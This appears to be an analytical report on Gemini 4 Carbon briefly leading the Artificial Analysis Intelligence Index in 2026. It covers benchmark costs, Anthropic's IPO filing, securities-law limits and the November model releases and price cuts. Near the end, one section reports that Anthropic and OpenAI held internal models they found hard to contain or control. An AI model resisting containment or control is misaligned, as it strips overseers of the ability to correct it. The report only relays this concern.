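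Carbon's cost is less impressive when compared with OpenAI's models. At list price, Carbon scored two points more than Astra but cost about 24% more. It scored four points more than GPT-6.1 Sol but cost six times as much. Those four points would rarely justify the extra cost for work that Sol can do reliably, but they might for a task where one failure costs more than the model does, such as a long engineering job that someone would have to restart.

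Carbon's introductory price of $3.88 per task made it cheaper than Astra, which it also outscored, but it still cost three times as much as Sol. Artificial Analysis had led with the discounted price when it first tested Argon, but later used list prices for both Carbon and Argon in its charts. List prices were less flattering to Google but more useful to anyone planning more than a few weeks ahead.

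These costs apply only to version 5. Artificial Analysis adds up each test's charges for fresh and cached input, reasoning and answers, divides the total by the number of tasks, and applies the same weights as for the scores. On version 4.3.2, an average task cost $5.98 with Opus 5.5 and $3.26 with Astra. Those costs rose by 68% and 91% in version 5 because the tests changed, since neither company had raised its prices.

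Effort settings also matter more than before. On version 5, Sonnet 5.5's scores differ by 29 points between low and max effort, up from 20 on version 4.3. The range for GPT-6.1 Sol doubled from 10 points to 20. A company that runs its models at low or medium effort to save money could therefore see a quite different ranking from the published one.

Carbon and Opus 5.5 were both running at full effort, so Carbon's "high" setting did not put it at a disadvantage against rivals set to "max". High was the top setting for Argon, and Google added a higher one only with Hydrogen in November.

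Carbon was fairly slow, at about 36 minutes per task and 57 tokens a second, according to later figures from Artificial Analysis. *Claude Opus 5.5 Tops AI Index With Score of 58* (Blake, 2026) gives a standard speed of 95 tokens a second for Opus 5.5, so its 173,000 output tokens would take about 30 minutes. Opus 5.5 may therefore have finished sooner despite writing more, though the two speeds may have been measured under different conditions.

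### First place for a model that few could use

Carbon passed Opus 5.5 in the Intelligence Index but did not replace it in most customers' work. On 28 October, Opus 5.5 was still the highest-scoring model a software company could buy.

*Google Unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, Tops AI Intelligence Ranking* (Levytam, 2026) mentions the restricted access alongside the score, as Artificial Analysis did. Readers who saw only a headline about the new number one could easily have assumed the model was on sale.

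Artificial Analysis did not explain how it got access to Carbon. Companies commonly arrange such access for a launch. OpenAI, for example, gave the firm access to GPT-5.5 before its April release so the firm could test all five effort settings. Google had presumably done the same for Argon.

Testing of Carbon probably began before version 5 was public. Carbon's result came less than two days after version 5 was published, and some of the tests allow an agent hundreds of steps per task. Artificial Analysis may therefore have known on 27 October, when it ranked Opus 5.5 first, that a better score was coming. It would have had good reason to keep quiet, since a firm that revealed unreleased models would soon lose its early access.

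That dependence on early access could bias Artificial Analysis, which also works with Google in other ways. On 10 November it partnered with Google DeepMind to launch the lab's test of knowledge work, Multimodal Knowledge Agent. The test is not part of the Index, and an Anthropic model was leading it a week later. The firm's post on Carbon also listed several areas where the model trailed. None of this suggests that the firm favored Google, but outsiders would have struggled to check whether it did, because most of the Index is based on private tests, Carbon was not on sale, and even the older version of the Index had cost $8,708 to run on Opus 5.5.

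Artificial Analysis had ranked unavailable models before. On 16 June, Artificial Analysis (2026) listed Claude Fable 5 as the leader on what was then the most heavily weighted test in the Index, while noting that nobody could currently use the model. In version 5, it called Kimi K3.1 Pro the best open-weight model, although Moonshot had not yet released the weights. The firm evidently ranks models it has been able to measure and states separately whether they are available.

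Carbon may not have appeared in every default view of the ranking before its general release. On 10 November, Blake still named Opus 5.5 as the leader, with 58 points among 132 models. Artificial Analysis may have hidden Carbon from some lists until customers could buy it. A simpler explanation is that Blake used an old page, since the article doesn't mention Carbon.

Carbon ranked second in the Coding Agent Index and fourth on WebDev Arena, so the claim that it was the best model overall rested mainly on the Intelligence Index.

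Carbon may never have been the highest-scoring model that anyone could buy. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 the day before Carbon went on general sale, and by mid-November Fable 5.2 was ahead of Carbon in the Index.

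## Anthropic's share offering, from the 26 October filing onward

Claude Opus 5.5 lost first place in the Intelligence Index two days after investors got their first detailed look at Anthropic's accounts. Fund managers were studying the company closely that week, so they could easily have noticed the setback. But they had no shares to sell yet, and Anthropic did not set a share price for another three weeks.

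Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) names Nasdaq as the exchange and ANT as the symbol, but leaves the price and the number of shares blank. The seven co-founders would together control 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a separate trust would choose most of the board. Outside investors would therefore get a share of future profits but little say in how the company earned them.

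### What the accounts showed

Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was fourteen times what it had been a year earlier. The main figures come from the filing, as reported by Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*, and Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*:

| Six months to 30 June | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.16 billion | $16.29 billion |
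| Computing and infrastructure costs | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
| Operating loss | $2.14 billion | $0.69 billion |
| Net loss | about $13 billion | $80.75 billion |

Anthropic's revenue rose from $4.73 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $11.56 billion in the second. Over the same period, it went from an operating loss of about $1.67 billion to an operating profit of $974 million, the only quarterly profit in the filing. Its computing costs were twice its revenue in the first half of 2025 and 55% of revenue in the first half of 2026.

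The net loss of $80.7 billion is a poor measure of how the business performed, because about $72.4 billion of it came from convertible notes and similar instruments, which Anthropic had issued to raise money and which turn into shares. Suppose a company issues a note that will convert into shares worth $1 billion, and the shares then triple in value. The company now owes shares worth $3 billion, and accounting rules make it record a $2 billion loss although it has paid nothing. Anthropic's loss was so large because its valuation had risen so much. Franzen identifies another $8.72 billion of non-cash charges, and together these items slightly exceed the net loss.

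Anthropic's operations brought in $3.93 billion more cash than they used, partly because of the timing of customer payments and bills. At the end of June the company held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, nearly as much as the $141.1 billion it had raised since its founding. It did not need the offering to pay that year's bills, but it had very large ones coming later.

### Computing bills that last for years

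Anthropic has promised to buy computing capacity well into the 2030s. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) sets out most of the terms in the October filing. The newsletter credits a bot as co-author, but its figures for the three cloud companies add up to the $269 billion that Rijo reports.

| Commitment | Amount | Period | Can Anthropic get out of it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | about $114.5 billion minimum | to July 2033 | Only after a serious breach by the supplier |
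| Amazon | $110.0 billion minimum | to April 2036 | Only after a serious breach by the supplier |
| Microsoft | $44.9 billion minimum | to May 2033 | Mostly as above, but it can cancel undelivered capacity |
| SpaceXAI | up to $120.5 billion | into 2029 | Yes, on 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
| One equipment lease | about $125.2 billion in rent | five years | Not reported |
| Further capacity on Google's TPU chips | estimated $125–150 billion | delivery from 2028 to 2031 | The amount depends on delivery and other conditions |

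Zinner cautions that adding up the whole column would be misleading, because some of these amounts are fixed minimums and others may never fall due. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) nevertheless puts the total at roughly $800 billion.

Anthropic's customers have made no comparable promises. Usage-based sales made up 80% of its first-half revenue, and much of its revenue comes without a long-term commitment. A customer who prefers another model can send fewer requests to Claude, but Anthropic must still pay its cloud suppliers "regardless of actual usage". Anthropic warns investors about this mismatch in its S-1.

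The mismatch is the best reason to think a rival's launch could matter to shareholders. If a tenth of usage moved to Gemini, Anthropic would quickly lose the revenue but save little on capacity it had already agreed to pay for. Falling prices would have a similar effect. OpenAI's half-price Terra was therefore at least as relevant to this risk as Carbon, because customers could buy it on the day of the filing.

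### What Anthropic told investors about its models

Dotson (2026) reports in *Anthropic files S-1 paperwork for blockbuster AI IPO* that Anthropic told investors its success depends largely on continuing to develop "the most advanced and capable AI models". Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals unless its AI helps build better AI, a process it calls closing the loop.

That warning is about staying at the front over several years. A company can do so even when another firm's model leads an index by one point for a few weeks, as Anthropic and OpenAI had both done earlier in 2026. Google's rate of improvement would matter more to investors who took the warning seriously, and by that measure Argon's 23-point gain over Google's previous large model, four weeks earlier, was more significant than Carbon's narrow lead.

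Anthropic also told investors not to expect the same growth again, saying it could not assure them that revenue would "continue to grow at all", as quoted in IANS's *AI firm Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO, reports $16.3 billion half-year revenue* (2026). Such warnings are standard in a prospectus and protect a company from lawsuits, but this one had some substance because growth had already slowed.

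Competition was one of many risks listed in the filing. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the warnings fill about 94 of roughly 300 pages. They include AI systems that take harmful actions at scale, accidents too costly for the insurance industry to cover, and a dispute with the Pentagon that could lead customers to delay purchases. In October, the US Federal Trade Commission had demanded information from Anthropic about consumer protection, privacy and security.

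Anthropic said it had at times wanted more computing capacity than cloud providers were willing to sell it. A strong competitor would hurt its business less during such a shortage, because other customers would be waiting to use any capacity that departing customers freed up.

### Google as rival, shareholder and supplier

Google competes with Anthropic for customers, owns part of it and sells it computing power. It also resells Claude through Google Cloud's marketplace, so it can earn money when a customer chooses Claude over Gemini.

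Google bought about $10 billion of non-voting Anthropic shares under an agreement signed in March. Anthropic can ask Google for up to $20 billion more until December 2030, and had drawn none of it by the end of June. The agreement limits Google to 14.99% of the company, and a similar agreement limits Amazon to 12%, although each investor can waive its own limit.

*Anthropic IPO set to price at the top of its range* (Dina, 2026) reports that the two together stood to own over a quarter of Anthropic after the offering. If both stayed within their limits, Google's stake must have been between about 13% and 15%. At the eventual offering price, which valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, that stake would be worth roughly $200 billion. A 6% fall in Anthropic's value would then cost Google about $12 billion on paper, slightly more than Google Cloud's operating profit for the third quarter.

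Alphabet's shareholders would have had trouble seeing this in its filings. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared Anthropic's amended prospectus with its partners' 2026 filings. Only Amazon, Broadcom, Nscale and SpaceX had a relationship with Anthropic that both sides named.

Google had one financial reason to want a low offering price. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option and TPU Use* (2026), Google had an option to buy up to $10 billion of additional shares at that price in a private sale, and the filing showed no sign that it had used the option. At $83 a share, $10 billion buys about 120 million shares, so each dollar off the price would save Google about $120 million.

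The published valuations imply that Anthropic had about 18 billion shares, counting those it had promised but not yet issued. Google's existing stake would then be at least 2.3 billion shares, so a lasting fall of one dollar in the share price would cost it $2.3 billion, nearly twenty times what it would save. Google would lose nothing from a brief fall on shares it did not sell, but deliberately pushing down the price for a few weeks to get a small discount would have been a strange plan with obvious legal risks.

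Anthropic's computing contracts with Google set minimum payments that do not depend on how well Claude sells, but Anthropic must have the money to make them. A successful share offering would make those payments more certain. Google also gains if Anthropic grows beyond the minimum, since heavier use of Claude requires more chips.

An amended filing reported on 2 November, five days after Carbon's launch, raised the minimum Google stood to earn from Anthropic by $6.8 billion, to $121.3 billion, and left the figures for Amazon and Microsoft unchanged (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*). The increase may come from a contract that Anthropic had signed earlier but not included in the October filing.

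These ties make it unlikely that Google as a whole wanted the offering to fail. They are weaker evidence about the motives of DeepMind, whose job is to build the best model and which had fought with Google Cloud over chips that summer. The people who scheduled Carbon may simply have wanted to beat Claude and win Anthropic's customers, without considering the share offering or Alphabet's investments.

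Google's relationship with Anthropic also made the filing easier to anticipate. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the contracts Anthropic published with its S-1 include financing agreements with Google, with the revenue targets behind Google's funding blacked out. Companies normally warn a partner before publishing a joint contract, and often agree on what to hide. Google therefore probably knew that the filing was close, and perhaps knew the exact day, but had no similar source of information about OpenAI's plans for Terra. Google could have deliberately timed its launch around the filing, but the same contracts gave it a motive not to.

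### What Anthropic could say in public

US securities law restricts what a company can say while it is preparing to sell shares. Before it files publicly, it generally cannot offer them to the public. Between the filing and the registration taking effect, it can make oral offers, but written offers generally have to be in, or come with, a prospectus that meets legal requirements. It cannot complete any sale until the registration takes effect.

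People often call this the quiet period, although the law restricts only offers, not speech in general. Regulators define an offer broadly, so an interview that stirs up enthusiasm for a company can count as one even if nobody mentions the shares.

Several rules protect certain kinds of statement. One is Rule 135, which lets a company announce a planned offering in a few basic facts. Anthropic (2026) published a short notice under this rule on 1 June, when it submitted a confidential draft of its S-1. On 26 October, Anthropic (2026) announced the public filing almost as briefly, warning that it could not yet sell shares or accept offers to buy them.

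Rule 169 is the useful rule for a product launch. It lets companies that are not yet public keep publishing the kind of factual business information they have published before, including advertisements and product news. The information must be meant for customers or suppliers, not investors, and must appear in much the same way as in the past. The rule does not cover forecasts or information about the offering.

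Anthropic could therefore answer Carbon with a new model, a table of test results or a price cut. It released a new model, Claude Fable 5.2, on 9 November, two weeks after the filing. Anthropic had released models throughout the year, so it could easily defend another launch as normal business.

Answering investors' worries directly would have been much riskier. If an executive had told a newspaper that Carbon would not hurt Claude's sales, or that the next Claude would soon regain first place, regulators could have treated the remark as promotion of the shares. Anthropic could make such claims in its prospectus, where it would be legally responsible for anything misleading, or in meetings with investors.

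Google had no share offering under way, so it could praise Carbon freely. This gave it a small advantage over Anthropic in late October, but only in discussing the two companies' prospects. Anthropic was hardly at a disadvantage in discussing the models themselves, which customers would mostly care about.

The law also requires a prospectus to include whatever a reasonable investor would consider important. If Anthropic had thought losing first place met that standard, it would have had to disclose the loss, and it could conveniently have done so in the amendment reported on 2 November or the one of 10 November. Coverage of those amendments focused on the larger payments to cloud companies and the terms of the share sale.

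### From the price range to the first day of trading

A company that starts with a confidential draft must make its filing public at least 15 days before it begins a roadshow, a series of presentations to investors. Anthropic filed publicly on 26 October and began its roadshow on 10 November, the earliest date the rule allowed. Anyone who knew the rule could have worked out that date on the day of the filing.

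If Google had wanted to disturb the offering, the roadshow would have been a better time than 28 October, because investors were then deciding how much to pay. Google did open Carbon to all paying customers on 10 November, and it released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November, the day Anthropic set its price. The 10 November date fits the thirteen-day wait that Google had already used for Argon. Anthropic still sold its shares for more than it had planned.

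On 10 November Anthropic (2026) proposed to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. All but about 24 million were new shares, whose proceeds would go to the company. The banks could sell up to 123.75 million more if demand was strong. At $78 a share the offering would raise $64.35 billion, and Anthropic planned a separate private sale worth $26 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Sets IPO Price Range at $70 to $78 as Roadshow Begins* (2026).

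Banks received an earlier version of the terms late on 9 November, and Anthropic withdrew it within hours, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. The final version was smaller and cheaper, and companies that supply AI chips were to buy shares alongside the public. Carbon had been public for twelve days by then, so it probably did not cause a change made overnight.

Expectations moved a good deal over the five weeks before trading began:

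| Date | What people expected or paid | Value of Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| May | Last private funding round | $965 billion |
| Before mid-October | Informal estimates | about $2 trillion |
| 26 October | Estimate on the day of the filing | about $1.5 trillion |
| 10 November | Price range of $70–78 | $1.26–1.4 trillion |
| 18 November | Offering price of $83 | about $1.5 trillion |
| 19 November | First trade at $111.50 | just over $2 trillion |
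| 19 November | Closing price of just over $97 | about $1.75 trillion |

Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026) cites reports that strong demand pushed the price well beyond expectations. Revell's *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (2026) reports that up to 20% of the shares were set aside for small investors.

The offering raised $81.3 billion, which CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) compares with SpaceX's $75 billion in June. At $83 a share, Anthropic sold about 980 million shares, so it must have enlarged the sale after 10 November. The $81.3 billion is a record only if SpaceX's total leaves out the extra shares its banks sold. *Anthropic files for its IPO* (Primack, 2026) puts the total with those shares at nearly $86 billion.

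Trading began on 19 November. The shares opened 34% above the offering price (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*) and closed 17% above it (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). Someone who bought at the opening price had lost about 13% by the close. US share indexes were at their lowest in seven months that day.

Employees were also allowed to sell 10% of their shares that day, which may have held the price down. *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* (Dina, 2026) reports that the investment firm Needham nevertheless started coverage with a buy recommendation and a price target of $150, about 80% above the offering price. Google's stake gained about $30 billion on paper between the pricing and the close.

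### How much first place mattered to investors

Investors had good reason to care how Anthropic's models compared with its rivals'. Anthropic's revenue grew by 45% in the third quarter, to $16.8 billion, after growing by 144% in the second. Mowshowitz blames much of the slowdown on a period when Claude had become less competitive. Users disliked several versions of Opus before 5.5, Fable's customer data retention rules put some of them off, and OpenAI's Astra was impressive. Demand may also have been weaker because of the summer.

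Mowshowitz published this on the morning of 28 October, a few hours before Google announced Carbon, so the new ranking did not influence the argument. If the argument is right, falling behind can cost Anthropic billions of dollars in a quarter. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that Anthropic's lead "could be fleeting" and pointed to Google's plan to raise $80 billion for AI.

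But this kind of damage takes months, and it happens only if customers have something else to buy. On 28 October they could not buy Carbon. Opus 5.5 was five weeks old by then and much better liked than the models that Mowshowitz blames. For an investor, third-quarter revenue would have been better evidence of whether customers were leaving than a one-point change in an index.

The largest reported fall in Anthropic's expected value was reported on 26 October, two days before Google announced Carbon. Dotson, citing Reuters, wrote that estimates had dropped from $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion after Anthropic showed figures to investors. The $2 trillion estimate may never have been very reliable, since Mowshowitz estimates from prediction markets that the third-quarter figures reduced Anthropic's value by only about 4%. Primack still mentioned $2 trillion on the day of the filing.

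Estimates fell further between the filing and the roadshow, from $1.5 trillion to about $1 trillion before Anthropic published its range, according to Parekh. If that drop came after 28 October, Carbon could have contributed to it. But shares in AI companies were falling generally, and *Anthropic sets IPO range valuing it at up to $1.4 trillion* (Nolan, 2026) gives that fall as background to the modest range. A sell-off across the industry would have reduced what investors would pay for Anthropic whichever model ranked first.

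Companies and their banks also tend to start with a cautious price range so that they can raise it later, which means the 10 November range probably understated what investors were willing to pay. The offering price, a better measure, valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion. This was the same as the estimate on the day of the filing, even though Google had since launched Carbon and two more Gemini models, and AI shares had generally fallen.

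Carbon may still have had an effect. Fable 5.2 had overtaken it in the Index by the time Anthropic set its price, and the price might have been a little higher without Carbon. Any lasting effect was too small to distinguish from market movements, and small compared with the half a trillion dollars by which estimates had fallen before Carbon came out.

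## Carbon's general release and the rivals' next models in November

Google opened Gemini 4 Carbon to paying customers at 11 a.m. Eastern time on Tuesday 10 November 2026. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 the day before, and it had already taken first place in the Intelligence Index. By 18 November OpenAI and Google itself had each released a higher-scoring model too, and Carbon was fourth.

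### What customers got on 10 November

Developers could now use Carbon through Google's paid API, and companies could use it in Gemini for business. Among consumers, only AI Ultra subscribers got it, in the Gemini app, AI Mode and Antigravity. Franzen gives US prices of $99.99 a month for the basic Ultra plan and $199.99 for one with higher usage limits. Carbon's consumer release was narrower than Argon's, which had also gone to subscribers on the cheaper Pro plan.

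The introductory price was still $2/$10, but it now had an end date of 30 November. Google Cloud customers received the discount as credits worth half of what they had spent. The discount didn't apply to the version of Carbon with fewer cybersecurity guardrails, which cost $4/$20 from the start.

Google could no longer advertise first place in the Intelligence Index, so it promoted its results on narrower tests. Newzroom dot Africa's *Google makes Gemini 4 Carbon available to developers and enterprises* (2026) reports that Google claimed first place on CursorBench 4.0, Perplexity's WANDR and Zapier's AutomationBench, at less than half the cost per task of the best outside model. Google also claimed second place on its own Multimodal Knowledge Agent test, at less than a sixth of the leader's cost. If Google calculated these costs at the introductory price, both cost advantages would have halved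 on 1 December, and the advantage on the first three tests could have almost disappeared.

Some of the new security results came from Project Fortify, Google's internal system for finding, sorting and repairing software flaws. On an internal benchmark, Carbon found every flaw it was supposed to find, and 95% of the findings it then judged to be real were real. Google's researchers also used Carbon to show that attackers could exploit two known bugs, which helped get both reclassified as critical. The results are useful, but Google chose the benchmark and the examples, as it had for Argon.

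Google also previewed /swarm, an Antigravity feature that divides a long project among several agents. Google suggested using Carbon for reasoning and checking, and faster, lighter models for work that agents can do in parallel. This was sensible advice because Carbon took about 36 minutes per task. Two days later, Google released Gemini 4 Hydrogen, a fast model.

### The thirteen-day wait

Carbon went on general sale on 10 November, a date anyone could have predicted on 28 October by assuming that Google would repeat Argon's thirteen-day wait. Google could therefore have chosen that date without knowing about Fable 5.2 or the investor roadshow that Anthropic began the same day.

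Carbon was first in the Index from 28 October. If Google had been timing the release around its rivals, it would have had a good reason to hurry, because a day of sales before another model overtook Carbon would have been worth more than a day afterwards. Google waited, and it may have had to because it had not finished adjusting the safeguards, but in that case too the date had little to do with OpenAI or Anthropic.

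Google broke with this routine on 18 November, when it announced Gemini 4 Neon in a post by Kavukcuoglu (2026), *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon*. Artificial Analysis noted the same day that Pro and Ultra subscribers could use the model in Antigravity's command-line version. Neon scored higher than Carbon, so Google evidently did not make customers wait for every strong model. Perhaps the safeguards developed for Carbon also worked for Neon, or perhaps Google finished testing Neon before announcing it.

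Anthropic could have predicted Carbon's release date as easily as anyone else. It may have released Fable 5.2 on 9 November to keep Carbon from going on sale as the top-ranked model. But the roadshow also gave Anthropic a reason to want a new model out by 10 November, and there is no direct evidence for either motive.

### Twelve days in first place

Carbon led the Intelligence Index for about twelve days, from 28 October until Fable 5.2 overtook it on 9 November or early on 10 November. Claude Opus 5.5 had led for at least thirty days.

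The public could not use Carbon while it was first. Franzen already named Fable 5.2 as the leader in a report that appeared six minutes after Kavukcuoglu announced Carbon's general release. Until then, only the approved security teams and a few testers and reviewers outside Google could use Carbon.

Four notable models followed within ten days, counting two from OpenAI on the same day but leaving out Hydrogen:

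| Release (2026) | Model | Index score | List price | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 65 | $8/$40 | $26.54 |
| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 60 | $4/$20 | $7.76 |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra (max) | 62 | $8/$40 | |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Sol (max) | 57 | $2/$10 | about $0.94 |
| 18 November | Gemini 4 Neon (xhigh) | 61 | $3/$15 | $6.44 |

Carbon and Opus 5.5 each score one point higher here than at their debuts, and Opus 5.5 stood at 59 by mid-November. The figure for Sol's cost is based on Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), which reports that Sol matched the old GPT-6 Astra at about 15% of Astra's cost per task.

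Fable 5.2 led Carbon by five points, a much larger lead than Carbon had held over Opus 5.5. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* also ranks it as the most expensive per task of 73 comparable models. It cost 3.4 times as much as Carbon at list price and almost seven times as much during the discount. The cost per task had roughly doubled from Fable 5.1's $13.04, even though Anthropic had cut the token price by a fifth.

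Most users would not have noticed those points either. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Mowshowitz (2026) judged that Fable 5.2 was worth using for difficult, complex or long tasks, but that for most purposes it would not be noticeably better than Opus 5.5, which scored six points lower. If six points made little difference to everyday work, the single point between Carbon and Opus 5.5 in October can hardly have made any.

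GPT-6.2 Astra passed Carbon by two points on the Index despite a hallucination rate of 59%, compared with 11% for Carbon in October. Carbon's low hallucination rate had earlier put it first, and the difference was worth about 2.4 points to Carbon, so Astra must have led by more than four points on the rest of the Index.

Astra also took the lead in Terminal-Bench-Science, one of the four tests in which Carbon had come first. It came second to Fable 5.2 in HLE-Diamond, another of the four. OpenAI's coding results were weaker. Astra scored no higher than its predecessor in the Coding Agent Index, and Sol scored three points lower, mainly because it left important facts out of its answers to questions about code.

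### Neon, and Google's progress in coding

Neon placed only third in the Index, but it did more than Carbon to fix Google's old weakness in coding. In Antigravity, it scored 59 on the Coding Agent Index, about level with Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, which both scored 58 in Anthropic's Claude Code. Carbon scored 55. The average coding task cost $6.86 with Neon, $12.61 with Opus 5.5 and $15.47 with Fable 5.2.

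Neon also finished an average Intelligence Index task in about 21 minutes, 40% less time than Carbon. It used about 15% more output tokens than Carbon, so it cost less only because its token price was lower and finished sooner only because it ran faster.

The most useful comparison for Google's customers was with Neon at high effort, which matched Carbon's score for less than $3.88 per task, under half of Carbon's cost at list price. Moving up to xhigh raised Neon's cost by at least two-thirds and its score by about one point. On GDP.pdf, the test of long professional documents, Neon's score fell from 33.4% at high to 28.0% at xhigh.

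Neon made Carbon unnecessary for most purposes eight days after Carbon's general release. Artificial Analysis counted Neon as Google's fourth model in seven weeks. The four announcements came 28, 15 and 6 days apart.

Neon came out one day after GPT-6.2 Astra and on the day Anthropic priced its shares. But Anthropic, Google or OpenAI released a model on five of the eight weekdays from 9 to 18 November, so such coincidences mean even less than they did in September.

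### Prices after 30 November

Google doubled the prices of Carbon and Argon on 1 December, as it had said it would. For example, the price of a coding agent's request with 20,000 input tokens and 5,000 output tokens rose from 9 cents to 18 cents (Faisal, 2026, *Google Doubles Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon Prices as Introductory Rates End*). The cached-input price also doubled, from $0.10 to $0.20 per million tokens, so companies could not avoid the increase by reusing stored text.

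They could largely avoid it by switching to Neon, where the same request would cost 13.5 cents. An average Index task with Neon at high effort cost less than $3.88, so a customer who moved from Carbon to Neon on 1 December could expect to pay no more per task than under the discount. The saving will shrink a little from 12 January 2027, when Google Cloud will charge $3.75 per million tokens for putting text into Neon's cache, 25% more than for ordinary input.

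Anthropic and OpenAI both cut prices in November, but neither cut looks like an answer to Google:

| Model | Before | After | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable | $10/$50 | $8/$40 | 9 November |
| GPT Astra | $10/$50 | $8/$40 | 17 November |
| GPT Sol | $2/$10 | $2/$10 | 17 November |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4/$20 | $4/$20 | No change by 1 December |

Opus 5.5 was Carbon's closest competitor, and for three weeks Carbon cost half as much per token. Anthropic did not change the price of Opus. It cut the price of Fable, a higher-tier model, but Fable still cost four times Carbon's introductory price and twice Carbon's list price.

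OpenAI's new price for Astra matched the one Anthropic had set for Fable eight days earlier. The two models had also cost the same before 9 November, so OpenAI was more likely responding to Anthropic than to Google. It had not changed Astra's price in October, although Argon's tokens cost a fifth as much and Opus 5.5 scored slightly higher in the Index at less than half the token price. OpenAI may also have planned the cut before Fable 5.2 came out, since it had been lowering prices with most of its new models.

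According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026), OpenAI said Astra beat Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam at 5% of the cost. It acknowledged that Fable's results excluded nine tasks on which a fallback model was used. OpenAI also cut Astra's cached-input price from $1 to $0.40 per million tokens.

GPT-6.2 Sol may have been the more serious competitor to Carbon. Its token price matched Carbon's introductory price but had no end date. Sol scored three points lower than Carbon in the Index, but its average task cost about a quarter as much as Carbon's at the introductory price and an eighth as much as at list price, so OpenAI could undercut Google on routine work without a price cut.

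### Whether first place brought Google business

There is very little public evidence that Carbon's lead won customers. Newzroom dot Africa names one company adopting the model, the drug-toxicity firm Axiom Bio, which said it was moving scientific analyses and agents to Carbon and Argon. Argon had ranked sixth, so Axiom Bio's decision can't have depended only on first place. Neither this account nor Franzen's gives customer numbers, contract values or market share.

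Carbon also had little time to make a commercial difference. It was on general sale at half price for three weeks, and it had been on general sale for only eight days when Neon offered similar results for less. Companies usually test a model before moving important work to it, and many that began testing Carbon on 10 November would still have been comparing it with Opus 5.5 when Neon appeared.

On 16 November, nearly three weeks after Carbon had come first in the Index, Mowshowitz described the hard tasks that suited Fable 5.2 and named Astra as the model people would previously have considered for them. This is only one writer's account, but it suggests that a new leader in a ranking does not immediately become the model people choose.

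OpenAI's sales apparently stalled in these months. Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating...* (2026), relaying a report in The Wall Street Journal, put the company's annualized revenue at about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier. Annualized revenue is usually a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve, so the figure implies a little over $4 billion a month. OpenAI, however, said it was "rapidly growing".

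Crediting this to Carbon would be a mistake, because customers could buy it for only the last 21 of those 61 days. Argon had been on sale since 13 October, and Anthropic had released Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 in late September. Customers who left OpenAI had several alternatives, and the revenue total does not show how many left.

OpenAI's own price cuts are at least as good an explanation. A customer who moved typical work from GPT-5.6 Terra to GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October paid about 55% less for it. OpenAI could therefore have handled much more work for developers without earning more from them. The cuts would not explain a slowdown in ChatGPT subscriptions, whose price did not fall, but the total does not separate subscriptions from API sales.

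In September, many outlets reported annualized revenue of $70 billion for OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (2026) explained that this figure included an upward adjustment to count sales through partners in full, as Anthropic does. Comparing it with November's $50 billion would therefore wrongly suggest that OpenAI's revenue had collapsed.

Google Cloud's fourth-quarter results will be the first to include Gemini 4 sales, but they will be hard to interpret because they will combine Carbon's revenue with that of Argon, Hydrogen and Neon, and with what Google earns from reselling Claude. Usage figures from a service that sells all three companies' models would be better evidence, especially figures for December, after Carbon's discount had ended.

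### The models nobody could buy

Axios reported on 24 November, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026), that Anthropic and OpenAI both had models far more powerful than the ones they sold. The companies had found these models hard to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed that the strongest ones could be released safely. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

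OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model inside the company does not make it safe. Neither company said how much stronger the internal models were, and "far more powerful" could mean many things.

Artificial Analysis could rank only the models that companies let outsiders test, which excluded any models Anthropic or OpenAI kept to themselves. Carbon's first place meant that Google had the highest-scoring model among those available for testing, but did not establish that Google had the best model in existence or that its research was ahead.

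Release dates are also a poor guide to when a company developed a model. Anthropic may have had Fable 5.2, or something better, well before releasing it twelve days after Carbon's announcement, so it was not necessarily a quick reply. Google's employees were already using a model called Carbon about three weeks before the announcement.

A company with finished models in reserve can more easily time their release deliberately. This is less true of the models in Axios' report. If a company holds a model back because it can't control it, a rival taking first place doesn't make the model safe to release.

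GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest example of how much such decisions can affect a ranking. OpenAI had scrapped the model, so the company's best entry in the Index on 28 October was still GPT-6 Astra, with 57 points. If GPT-6.1 Astra had been released and scored 60, Carbon would have debuted in second place.
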